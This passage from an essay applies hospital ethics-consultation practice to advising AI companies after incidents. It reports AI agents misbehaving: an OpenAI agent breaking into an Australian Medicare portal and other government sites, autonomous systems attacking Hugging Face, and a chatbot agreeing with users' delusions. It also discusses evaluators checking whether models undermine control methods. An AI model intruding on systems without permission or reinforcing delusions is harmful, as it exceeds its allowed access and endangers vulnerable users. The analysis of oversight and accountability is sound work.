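Fox and colleagues asked each active ethics service how it gathers information. The table shows the share of hospitals whose consultants "often" or "always" use each method.

| Method | 2017–18 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's chart | 93.2% | 87% |
| Talk to clinical staff one-on-one | 91.2% | 92% |
| Talk to the patient or family one-on-one | 70.0% | 78% |
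| Hold a group meeting that includes clinical staff | 67.2% | 67% |
| See the patient | 63.1% | 54% |
| Hold a group meeting that includes the family | 45.7% | 48% |
| Hold a group meeting that includes the patient | 30.5% | 29% |

Some of the imbalance is unavoidable because many of these patients are unconscious or too ill for a meeting. But that doesn't explain why relatives regularly join group meetings in fewer than half of hospitals, while staff join them in two-thirds. Respondents may have understood "often" differently, so small gaps mean little, but the gap of 21 percentage points between talking to staff and talking to patients or families is harder to explain that way.

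Hospitals are also more likely to require advance notice to the doctor than to the patient. Consultants must tell the attending physician before they begin in 55.1 percent of hospitals, but must tell the patient or surrogate in only 25.3 percent, down from 59 percent in 2000. The share requiring the patient's or surrogate's permission fell from 24 percent to 0.2 percent over the same period. Dropping the permission rule makes sense, because a nurse may need advice about a family that would refuse permission. That isn't a reason to stop notifying families, since notice alone doesn't let them block a consultation.

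Under the American standards, services should tell patients when someone has requested a consultation and seek their agreement to take part, according to Eijkholt's *Patient Participation in Clinical Ethics Interventions*. Most hospitals require less. Some services probably do this without being required to, so the survey can't show how many families find out late or never.

Hearing mostly from staff can change the question a consultant tries to answer. In the stroke case, a consultant who read the chart and spoke only to the doctors might ask whether they may overrule an unreasonable relative. A consultant who also heard from the son about the neurologist's early forecast would start by asking the doctors to tell the son how the outlook has changed.

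The order in which advisors speak to people also matters. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes a teaching hospital in California where the ethics team usually met the treating team within 24 hours and met the patient only as needed. In such a system, the consultants may already have formed an impression that the family then has to overcome. A family that hears about the meeting late also has less time to look for a letter or remember a conversation.

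Eijkholt describes a case in which staff nearly missed the most useful witness. A 51-year-old woman, Ms T, was unconscious after heart surgery, and her medical teams disagreed about whether to continue. She had asked them to consult her brother, but the surgeons thought she was delusional because she had also told them she had no family. A social worker found a close friend whom she called her brother. He described detailed conversations about her wish to live independently, and both teams then agreed that she would not have wanted further intervention. Eijkholt chose the case to support an argument for involving patients, so it shows how a record can mislead but not how often that happens.

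In much of Europe, staff often discuss a case without the patient or family. *Establishing Clinical Ethics Committees in Primary Care* examined 54 case discussions by committees in Norwegian municipal care. Staff attended 40 of them, relatives 10 and patients none. In *Patient participation in Dutch ethics support*, 12 of the 34 people who answered a question about direct involvement said they never or hardly ever involved the patient. By contrast, Eijkholt cites American studies in which consultants engaged the patient in 73 to 96 percent of cases.

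### The Great Ormond Street ruling

In *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children NHS Foundation Trust v MX* (2020), an English judge examined the effects of leaving a family out. The case concerned X, a nine-year-old girl with a severe brain injury, chronic lung disease and a failing transplanted kidney. She had spent only 16 days at home in more than seven years. On May 12, 2020, she returned to intensive care at the London hospital.

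Three days later the hospital's ethics committee agreed that further invasive treatment was not in X's interests and that doctors should concentrate on her comfort. Nobody had invited her parents or put their views before the committee. Staff told them the outcome later that day. Two weeks after the meeting, the hospital applied to the High Court for permission to withhold treatment.

Ms Justice Russell accepted that doctors sometimes need to talk frankly without relatives in the room. But she wrote that failing to consult the family at all beforehand "cannot be good practice and should generally be unacceptable". Even a hurried meeting could have considered a letter or notes from the parents, and the committee had time to meet again as the case developed. Telling the parents afterwards did not repair the process and, in her view, added to their anxiety and sense of exclusion. The hospital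 later apologised, saying it had called the meeting urgently because X's condition was changing fast.

The committee may still have been right about most of the medicine. After two mediation meetings and reports from independent specialists, the parents stopped opposing most of the limits the hospital wanted, including those on ventilation and kidney treatment. They still disagreed about whether X could return to intensive care and whether she could have Optiflow, a device that blows oxygen through the nose.

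X's parents had relevant knowledge on both points. The lead doctor suspected that Optiflow distressed X, but her father told the court that she had used it several times before and nobody had ever raised this concern with him. An independent specialist instructed by the hospital called it a gentle treatment that children generally tolerate well, and Russell was not persuaded that it had been the main cause of X's distress. The father also pointed out that X was blind and could not perceive light, so the constant lighting of an intensive care unit would not disturb her sleep much. The committee never had the chance to consider any of this, though we can't know whether it would have changed the committee's advice in May.

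### Guidance on hearing from families

In *A wake-up call for clinical ethics committees*, Sokol (2020), a barrister who has sat on several such committees, wrote that committees must now review the quality and fairness of their work. He wondered whether some would collapse under the new expectations, or whether doctors would stop bringing them cases.

The next detailed guidance also came from a judge. In *Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust v Verden* (2022), a court had to decide whether William Verden, a 17-year-old with kidney failure, should go on the waiting list for a transplant. He had a learning disability and autism and could not make the decision himself. An ethics committee had heard from several of his clinicians but not directly from his parents. Mrs Justice Arbuthnot suggested dividing such meetings into two parts, one for the parents and one for the clinicians, which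 would give the committee a better idea of William's wishes and quality of life.

Great Ormond Street already had a similar procedure, which Brierley, Archard and Cave, in *Involving parents in paediatric clinical ethics committee deliberations*, describe in detail. The first parent to attend, in 2008, treated the meeting like a trial and gave evidence to a room full of strangers. The committee has since settled on three stages:

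- **Before the meeting:** the chair meets the parents, and the child if appropriate, explains the process and listens to their concerns.
- **During the meeting:** the parents attend the middle third and may bring a relative, a friend or a faith leader. Clinicians who aren't essential leave. The parents give their views, hear the medical teams and ask questions.
- **After the meeting:** within hours, the chair and the lead clinician explain the conclusions to the parents. A summary goes into the child's notes within days.

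Two of these three writers sit on the committee, so their report that parents overwhelmingly support the process is not strong evidence. They acknowledge exceptions, including families already in serious conflict with the hospital. Many people harmed in an AI incident will be in a similar position.

A survey cited by Brierley and colleagues found that Great Ormond Street's committee was the only one in the United Kingdom that regularly invited families. That committee still left out X's parents. Until recently, the team that brought a case could also veto the parents' attendance. An AI company that intends to let advisors meet the people it harmed should therefore put that commitment in writing, say how it applies in an emergency, and give no manager a veto.

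### The case against having families present

Dominic Wilkinson and Michael Dunn, who advise on clinical ethics in Oxford, responded to the Great Ormond Street ruling soon after it appeared. They thought the judge had partly misunderstood what ethics committees do. A committee helps doctors think through a decision that remains theirs, so it need not hear both sides as a court would. Wilkinson and Dunn point out in *Must Clinical Ethics Committees Involve Patients or Families in their Meetings?* that a doctor who consults the hospital's lawyers doesn't expect the lawyers to interview the patient.

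Wilkinson and Dunn also worry that inviting families to an ethics meeting could make a strained relationship more adversarial. Parents might think they have to win the committee over, or that it exists to take their side. Wilkinson and Dunn would instead require the doctor who refers a case to set out the patient's perspective separately from the medical facts. If the account seems thin, the committee can tell the doctor to find out more before it continues.

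Sokol replied beneath their article that an account from the referring doctor is hearsay from someone with "skin in the game". Wilkinson answered that a therapist can likewise help one partner in a troubled couple without interviewing the other. The therapist knows she has heard only one side and can encourage her client to imagine how the other partner sees things.

This is a good defence of private advice, but it fails if the client tells people at home that the therapist agrees with him. Wilkinson set aside what committees should do when they know a court may see their reasoning. An AI company usually wants to tell the public that it consulted experts, and may want to tell a court too. If it plans to do either, the advisors should hear from the people harmed and not rely only on the company's description of them.

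The available evidence on whether taking part in ethics consultation burdens families is fairly reassuring. Eijkholt cites Norwegian studies in which patients and relatives who took part valued it more than they felt burdened by it. Some Norwegian committees now invite relatives routinely. They report that relatives add important and sometimes vital information, according to *It scares me to know that we might not have been there!*, a study of parents of seriously ill children. But people who accept such an invitation are probably more willing to talk than those who decline, so taking part should always be voluntary.

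Vic Larcher, a former chair of the Great Ormond Street committee, and Joe Brierley proposed a compromise in the same exchange. The ethics service first meets the clinicians. One or two of its members then talk to the family separately and report back at a second meeting with the clinicians. This suits AI incidents because someone who has just left hospital would not have to face the company's executives or lawyers.

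In the chatbot case, no such meeting can include everyone. If 300 users or relatives have complained, the company could forward a letter from the advisors to 30 of them, chosen at random, who would reply directly to the advisors. People who complain may differ from those who never noticed a problem, so the advisors should also speak to an organisation for people with psychosis. A psychiatrist should help plan the conversations, since a user who still believes the chatbot might take a call from the company's ethicist as confirmation of what it said. If someone is suing the company, the advisors should go through that person's lawyer.

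The advisors should tell harmed users at the start that they can't promise compensation or any particular decision. Brierley and colleagues identify false expectations as the main risk of involving families, and harmed users are likely to have them too.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Companies have made larger promises about access to their own records and staff than about access to the people they have harmed. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

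On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would place staff inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organisations study whether AI models behave as intended and whether a company would notice if its models did not. They are auditors rather than moral advisors, but the arrangement is a useful guide to how much OpenAI will show outsiders.

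The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

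Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "tell you what you're missing". None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

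OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally.

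In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

The rule about unapproved employees is important because it could discourage them from speaking to evaluators. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning would have to let OpenAI know before explaining why to an evaluator, and she might well decide to say nothing. In the stroke case, this would be like making the nurse tell the doctors before she spoke to the ethics consultant. The missing Slack access is easier to defend, since those messages include private matters and security details that evaluators don't need. A reasonable compromise would let evaluators search the messages about a particular model or incident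 after someone independent had removed private material.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how much its findings cover. This term is worth copying. METR made a similar disclosure in June, stating at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had evaluated the model under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post (METR, 2026). A nondisclosure agreement that must itself be kept secret would be much worse, because readers would not know to be cautious.

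### Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars and philosophers

Since late 2025, Anthropic has met religious scholars, clergy and philosophers to discuss how its Claude models ought to behave. These meetings are one of the clearest examples of an AI company seeking moral advice from outsiders, but they were not a response to an incident. Nobody asked the participants what the company owed a particular person or whether it should withdraw a model.

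Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah explained the aim at the Vatican in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical about AI (an encyclical is a formal letter on Catholic teaching). "These are not questions a lab can answer," Olah said, and he added that religious traditions had carried them for millennia. That month the company wrote that it had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and hoped to include more. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) reported that the company did not list the traditions.

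The meetings took place under nondisclosure agreements, which Anthropic lifted in the summer of 2026. They were still in force when the company described the meetings in May, so participants may not have been free to give their own version. A company can have good reasons for confidentiality, such as allowing candid discussion of an unreleased model. But when only the company can speak, the public learns that experts took part but not whether they objected to anything.

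Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads an initiative on ethics and AI at the University of Notre Dame, later described attending a meeting that included Christians of several denominations. Anthropic first explained its models in layman's terms. The visitors then gave feedback and discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read. Sullivan was more impressed by how rigorously Anthropic engaged with religion than she had been in her conversations with other technology companies. She compared the company's culture to that of a good college campus and called the meetings "pretty nerdy", which she meant as praise.

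The critics ABC News quotes mostly object to how companies understand religion. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, says people commonly treat religion as a rule book, which fits scriptural religions such as Christianity, Judaism and Islam better than others. A company that tries to extract moral principles from every tradition could therefore favour some and distort the rest. Other scholars and believers point out that traditions contradict one another, so averaging them may produce a morality nobody holds. There has also been little public scrutiny of what the companies hope to gain.

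Sullivan's account partly answers the worry that the meetings were only for show. But one satisfied participant can't speak for more than 15 groups, and she described the quality of the conversation, not whether it changed a model. Keane's criticism would apply even to a company that adopted every principle it heard.

For general questions about how a chatbot should behave, a clear explanation from the company followed by a long discussion may be enough. After an incident, the same format would repeat the mistake in the Great Ormond Street case, because the scholars would be responding to the company's account of what happened, with none of the people harmed there to correct it. A religious scholar can explain what a tradition teaches about repairing a wrong, but can't report what a particular user went through, even if that user shares the scholar's faith.

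### What to ask for

An advisor should ask for access before accepting the job, since a company has more reason to agree while it still wants to use the advisor's name. The following requests cover most incidents.

| Request | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Records of the incident, plus a random sample of similar cases | Staff may pick examples that make the incident look unusual |
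| Earlier warnings | Complaints, failed tests and staff concerns, with dates and the names of managers who saw them | A company that knew about a danger owes more than one that did not |
| Rejected options | The other courses that managers considered and why they turned them down | The best option may already be on the list |
| Staff interviews | Private conversations with people the advisors choose, including those who disagreed | Managers may not know, or may not repeat, what junior staff think |
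| Contact with those harmed | A way to reach them without company staff present | They know effects that no log records |

The Tumbler Ridge case shows why advisors need to know about rejected options. If a briefing had mentioned only that OpenAI reviewed the account, found no imminent threat and banned it, an advisor would not have known that some employees had urged leaders to alert the police.

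A company may fairly withhold some of this material, but it can nearly always offer something useful in its place.

| What the company may withhold | What it should offer instead |
|---|---|
| Personal data, such as users' names and medical details | Records without identifying details, or supervised reading in a secure room if the details matter |
| Security details, such as instructions for repeating an intrusion | An explanation of the danger from a security specialist who has seen them and does not work for the company |
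| Privileged legal advice, meaning confidential communications with its lawyers | The underlying facts, without the lawyers' opinions about them |

Embarrassment and a general fear of lawsuits are not good reasons to withhold information. Claims of legal privilege need particular care. A company that shares a lawyer's letter with an outsider can lose its right to keep the letter from a court, so it may have an honest reason to refuse. But a manager could also copy a lawyer into every message about an incident and then claim that they are all privileged.

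### Settling disputes over access

The advisors can't judge whether a refusal is fair without seeing the material, and the company has an interest in the answer. Somebody else has to look. The terms of reference could include these clauses:

1. The company answers each request for access within two working days, or within 24 hours if people may still be in danger.
2. If it refuses, it describes the item, gives the reason and offers a substitute. An administrator outside the company keeps a list of requests and refusals.
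3. The advisors may take a refusal to a referee, such as a retired judge, whom both sides chose before any incident and whom the company has paid in advance. The referee reads the item in confidence and decides within three working days. For privileged material, the referee sees only a description, unless the company's lawyers agree on a safe way to share more.
4. While a dispute continues, the advisors' deadline moves back by the same number of days. The company does not relaunch the product in the meantime.
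5. If the company ignores the referee, the advisors may resign or give conditional advice that names the missing material. They also inform the board committee responsible for safety.
6. Employees may contact the advisors without telling a manager, and the advisors do not pass on their names.
7. Any nondisclosure agreement lists what it covers and when it ends. It never prevents advisors from disclosing that they advised the company, what terms they worked under or what kinds of material it refused them. It also leaves them free to warn the authorities about a danger to life.

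In the chatbot case, the advisors might ask for every warning that staff raised before the update, and the company might withhold one email because a lawyer was copied on it. It appears on the list as a message from an engineer to a product manager, sent nine days before the launch, with the subject "test users agreeing with delusions". From that description, the referee could reasonably decide that the engineer was reporting a test result, not asking for legal advice. The company could then give the advisors the result and the date while its lawyers argue over whether to release the email itself.

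## Working from the facts to a recommendation

Advisors who have read the records and heard from the people involved still have to turn what they know into advice. For a long time hospitals had no agreed way of doing this. Ellen Fox, a physician who directed the ethics centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), explained in *Ethics center to standardize ethics consultations* that standards existed for consultants but not for the consultation itself. Her centre wrote a method for the VA's hospitals, and most of it suits AI incidents too.

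### The five steps of CASES

The method is called CASES, after its five steps: clarify, assemble, synthesize, explain and support. Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues write in *Ethics Consultation* that consultants should use it the way doctors use a standard format for taking a patient's history, considering every step even when some need little work.

| Step | What it produces | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
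| Clarify the request | A clear ethics question, and a shared idea of what the consultant will do | The consultant gives a quick informal answer based on one person's story |
| Assemble the information | A checked summary of the facts, the patient's wishes, other people's interests and relevant ethical guidance | The consultant accepts an opinion as a fact |
| Synthesize it | The acceptable options, the person entitled to choose, and a plan | The consultant calls a meeting before learning the facts |
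| Explain the result | A conversation with each main participant, and a written note | Only the person who asked hears the answer |
| Support the process | A later check on what happened, and a list of wider problems | The consultant stops once the note is written |

Wording the question can be the hardest part of the first step. Under the VA's formula, consultants state the conflict or uncertainty about values, then ask which actions are ethically justifiable. In the stroke case, they might ask, "Given that the doctors believe more treatment only prolongs her dying, and her son insists on it, is it justifiable to remove the ventilator?" Calling this a conflict between autonomy and beneficence (respecting someone's choices and doing them good) would be accurate but wouldn't help the family. The first wording may also turn out to be wrong, so the VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template*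 (2008) requires consultants to re-examine it after gathering the information.

The consultant should also find out what kind of help people want. The VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Sample* (2007) describes a case about a 72-year-old man in intensive care. The request is for a forum for discussion, help with a conflict and an explanation of the options, and the box for "recommendation for care" is empty.

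When gathering information, consultants have to watch for opinions that sound like facts. If a kidney specialist calls dialysis "futile", she may mean that it cannot work, or that it would work but isn't worthwhile for someone with this patient's cognitive impairments. Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues suggest asking her how likely the patient is to survive a week, a month or a year. They also warn that people give too much weight to whatever they hear first, and advise consultants to consider the opposite of their first impression.

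Synthesizing includes working out who has the right to decide, which alone resolves "a surprising number" of consultations. It also includes looking for options nobody has proposed, especially when two sides are stuck. A formal meeting can help, but relatives may not speak freely in front of several hospital staff, and nobody can check a new claim there, so the consultant should gather most of the facts beforehand. At the meeting, clinicians should say "1 in 100" instead of "rare", because people interpret "rare" very differently.

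The last two steps are easy to skip. In a private conversation about the result, someone who disagrees can point out a fact the plan doesn't account for, and the consultant may have to reconsider the plan. Later, the consultant should find out whether people followed the plan and, if not, why, since it may have needed staff the ward did not have.

The VA tested its ethics programme, which includes CASES, for a year at 25 facilities. Such a trial can show that staff can follow a method, but not that their advice improves. The main argument for CASES is that each step guards against a recognisable mistake. Its designers recommend using whichever steps are relevant when considering past cases or questions about an organisation's conduct, and PALTmed's *Creating ethics deliberating process* says it can also be used outside the VA.

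### Ethics facilitation

CASES relies on ethics facilitation, which leaves the choice among acceptable options to the people entitled to make it. ASBH describes facilitation as a middle course between two alternatives it rejects.

One is the consultant who imposes an answer. In the stroke case, a consultant might tell everyone to remove the ventilator because she herself would not want to live that way. She would be taking the decision from the patient's surrogate and replacing the patient's values with her own.

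The other is accepting any agreement the parties reach, such as when the doctor and husband of an unconscious Jehovah's Witness agree to give her blood, although she refused transfusions while she could still decide. Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues say the consultant should explain which law or policy rules the option out, and keep that separate from any personal opinion. If the doctor insists, the consultant should go to someone senior enough to change the outcome.

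Facilitation can become so narrow that it involves little ethics. In *Ethics Consults*, Rubenfeld (1998) discussed a study at an intensive care unit in Richmond, Virginia, where the consultants worked only to improve discussion among staff, gave no legal information and did not meet families. Rubenfeld thought "ethics consult" was probably the wrong name for this, though he accepted that intensive care teams sometimes need such help. In a more recent account reported by HCPLive (2026), a practitioner said that many cases shift once all the parties are in the same conversation, which may explain why teams need it.

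That is much harder to arrange after an AI incident. If the only people in the room are executives, engineers and lawyers, the advisor is only helping people on the same side agree. Advisors to a company therefore need to judge the options themselves more often than a hospital consultant does, and to say plainly which ones are unacceptable. Their equivalent of the senior doctor is the board committee responsible for safety.

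### One answer or several

Fox and colleagues asked the services in the national survey how their consultations ended. The first two columns of figures are averages across services. The last two show how many services always or never ended a case in a given way.

| Result | Share of cases, 2000 | Share of cases, 2017–18 | Services that never did this, 2017–18 | Services that always did this, 2017–18 |
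|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single best course of action | 46% | 46.3% | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| A range of acceptable actions | 41% | 49.6% | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| No specific recommendation | 13% | 4.1% | 74.3% | 0.9% |

An increase in recommendations that offer a range of options accounts for nearly all of the fall in cases without a recommendation. About a fifth of services gave the same form of advice in every case. This could reflect habit or just small numbers, since many services see only three cases a year.

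A single answer is most useful when time is short or only one option is defensible. It is also safer when whoever makes the choice would gain from choosing badly. But an advisor who gives a single answer may present a personal preference as the only ethical course. Offering a range of acceptable options is more honest when reasonable people would choose differently. For example, if a patient wants an unconventional treatment that is unlikely to cause harm, Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues think the doctor could justifiably provide it or refer the patient to someone who will.

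When an ethics consultant in a hospital gives a range of acceptable options, the choice often falls to the patient or surrogate, but after an AI incident it usually falls to the company. Suppose the advisor in the chatbot case says that a general notice and individual messages are both acceptable. The company then sends the general notice it had planned all along and truthfully announces that an ethicist approved it.

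A company can guard against this by writing down its preferred option before the advisors report and leaving the note with an outside administrator. If the range includes that option and the company chooses it, everyone can see that the company had already planned to, which may be fine but deserves an explanation. Advisors can also rank the options and attach conditions. For example, they might say that a general notice is acceptable if at least half of the affected users open it within a week, and that otherwise the company should contact them individually. This is still a range, but the company can't use it to justify doing the minimum.

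An advisor is sometimes right to make no recommendation, for instance when the question turns out to be legal. The advisor should then say who can answer it.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, runs the website. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had set the agent to research public spending on medicine. The government describes the information on the website as non-sensitive.

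The dates below come mainly from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past agent activity |
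| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Albanese dated the breach to June 18, probably because it was still the 18th in California. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice it, then waited at least 29 days to report it. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

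OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In September Albanese also said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, though investigations were continuing. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

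OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it should have handled its response better.

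The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but its later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which suited malicious hacking and were not designed for an incident like this. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no such duty yet.

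### The five steps applied to the breach

This example illustrates the advice a moral advisor and a security specialist might have given if OpenAI had called them on August 12, when its staff had recorded the breach but told nobody outside the company. Advisors who had seen the company's files might have reached a different conclusion.

**Clarify.** The advisors send away the questions that aren't theirs. Lawyers should say whether anyone committed an offence, and investigators should find out why the agent behaved as it did. Three ethics questions remain:

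1. Given that the agency needs to protect its system and OpenAI wants to be sure of its facts, whom should the company tell, and when?
2. Given that the agency never agreed to bear this risk, what does OpenAI owe it and the people it serves?
3. Given that research with agents is useful but this could happen again, what must be true before similar agents run?

In the "Assemble" step, the security specialist finds out which files the agent reached, whether it still has access and whether someone else could use the same weakness. The moral advisor looks for comparable cases, such as a doctor who discovers an error. The doctor is generally expected to tell the patient what is known and share the rest later, even if the error seems to have done no harm.

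Ethics consultants and outside advisors should both question loaded words. An engineer who calls the breach "minor" may mean that the agent opened few files, or that he doesn't think it matters. OpenAI's eventual email disclosed that an OpenAI model had got in, but it was about a "security vulnerability", a phrase that draws attention to the flaw in the agency's website and away from what OpenAI's agent did. Services Australia began by checking whether the flaw was real, as it would with any tip from the public.

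**Synthesize: whom to tell.** Early warnings are worth sending even though some will be wrong, which is the best argument for waiting. Suppose OpenAI suspects 100 intrusions and ten prove to be false alarms. Ten security teams lose a day's work, while the other 90 get up to a month longer to close a hole that a criminal might find. That is a good trade for the owners, and the decision is theirs. By waiting, OpenAI in effect decided for the agency that the portal would stay online with a weakness the agency knew nothing about. Kwon later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

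This question deserves a single answer:

> Call the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia within 24 hours, and tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator the same day. Explain that an OpenAI model entered the portal without permission, and say what you know it reached and what you have not yet established. Do not consider the message delivered until a named person has replied. Send an update every three days.

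The instruction about a reply matters because OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

The public should hear later, since an announcement before the repair could attract attackers. The released messages show government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. The agency should therefore choose the date, but it should be within 30 days of the repair. After those 30 days, OpenAI publishes its own account. Without a deadline, both organisations would have a reason to keep delaying an embarrassing announcement.

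**What OpenAI owes (Synthesize).** The company owes the agency at least an apology, the company's own evidence and the cost of the investigation. It should also delete its copies of the non-public files once the agency confirms that investigators no longer need them. Beyond that, a range of options is appropriate because the agency can choose among them. It might want money, help from OpenAI's security staff or an independent specialist paid for by OpenAI.

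OpenAI offered an Australian task force and support through credits from a $1 billion fund, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The credits may be valuable, but if agencies can spend them only on OpenAI's products, they also bring the company business. Repaying the cost of the breach in cash would avoid this.

Individual notices would probably frighten Medicare patients needlessly while there is no sign that the agent reached their records. If evidence emerges that it did, OpenAI should tell the agency within hours so that the agency can warn the patients.

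**Synthesize: running similar agents again.** The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The advisors would keep agents like it off the open internet until the company meets three conditions:

- A separate system watches each run and stops it if the agent tries to get past a restriction.
- A security specialist from outside the company has tested that system on imitation websites.
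- Someone is always on duty to notify the owner of any website an agent enters without permission.

Even then, some runs will go wrong, and the company has to decide how many it may accept. It helps to state the risk as a count, as it does at the bedside, because a small rate can sound negligible. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in a million failed, every billion runs would produce 1,000 intrusions into systems whose owners had not agreed to them. The specialist can estimate the rate, and the moral advisor's job is to ask whether 1,000 intrusions are tolerable and what the owners would say if consulted.

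White reports that OpenAI has since made incident reporting immediate and introduced an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions. Both changes are close to this advice, and an outside test would show how well the intervention system works.

**Explain and support.** The advisors take their conclusions to the person leading OpenAI's response, then discuss with Services Australia the parts that concern it. They also talk privately to anyone at OpenAI who argued for waiting, in case there was a reason the files don't show. The written report comes after these conversations.

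After a month they check whether a named person at each affected organisation has received the warning. With more than 100 organisations to notify, the company could repeat a bad choice of email address many times, so it should fix its notification procedure once for all of them.

### When advisors disagree

Real advisors may disagree more often than the ones in this example. Under CASES, consultants record whether the participants reached consensus and, if they didn't, recommend how to ease the remaining concerns and what to do next. This is good guidance for a dispute between a family and its doctors, but a panel also needs a way to handle disagreement among its own members, who may feel that a united report carries more weight.

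Pressure to agree can silence people even when the answer is obvious. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. When one other person answered correctly, they made about a quarter as many errors. Advisors know one another's names and have longer to think, so these figures won't apply to a panel. But the experiments are a good reason not to appoint a lone dissenter, such as one ethicist among five engineers.

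Groups can also miss an objection that nobody is trying to suppress. Garold Stasser and William Titus reported in 1985 that small groups of students often failed to pick the best candidate for student president when the information in that candidate's favour was split among the members. The groups mostly discussed what every member already knew. An AI panel is at particular risk because companies choose advisors for their different knowledge. Each advisor should therefore write a page of conclusions and worries before the first discussion, and the chair should circulate all the pages unedited.

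If a panel must be unanimous, its members will look for wording that everyone can accept. In the Medicare case, an advisor who wanted OpenAI to call the agency within 24 hours and another who would have allowed a month could both have endorsed a recommendation to notify it "promptly". OpenAI could then have waited 29 days and claimed to have complied. A chair who sees a vague word like that should ask each member to replace it with a number.

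A vote shows how the panel is split, but a three-to-two result doesn't show how strongly people feel or why. Three security specialists can also outvote two ethicists on a moral question. Voting is useful for choosing between two acceptable dates for a meeting or a deadline. On anything serious, the panel may report the vote count, but the company should weigh the members' reasons.

The panel should also work out what kind of disagreement it has. Suppose two advisors would let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet under the three conditions and a third would not. If the third expects the monitoring system to miss more failures, a test could settle the matter, and the panel should recommend one. If all three expect the same number of failures, no test will help, and the company needs to know that the objection is moral. The third advisor could write:

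> I accept my colleagues' estimate of how often these agents will fail, but I disagree that the company may impose those failures on website owners who have not agreed to the risk. It should use copies of websites, or sites whose owners have consented, even if the research takes longer.

A minority opinion like this carries risks for the company. A lawyer may quote it in court, and an advisor who enjoys attention may write one too readily. A company can also adopt the dissent just because it is cheaper, so a company that follows a minority should have to answer the majority's reasons in writing. But the third advisor's paragraph includes the option of asking website owners for permission, which the majority's three conditions left out. If the panel had insisted on consensus, OpenAI might never have considered it.

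## Recording and publishing the advice

A dissent like the third advisor's is useful only if someone writes it down and the right people can read it. Hospitals usually keep one record of an ethics consultation for the people treating the patient and another for the ethics service. An AI company's advisors also need a third record for the public, which the company has the most reason to want to control.

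### The chart note and the internal file

The consultant's note goes into the patient's chart, which everyone treating the patient can read. In the stroke case, a doctor on duty one Sunday who has never met the family could learn from the note what the daughter remembers of her mother's views and which options the consultant thought acceptable. The ethics service also keeps an internal file, which might include the consultant's interview notes and the nurse's worries about the doctors. The nurse might have said less if she had expected her words to appear in the chart.

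Fox and colleagues asked active services how they record their cases. The table shows the average share of cases across services.

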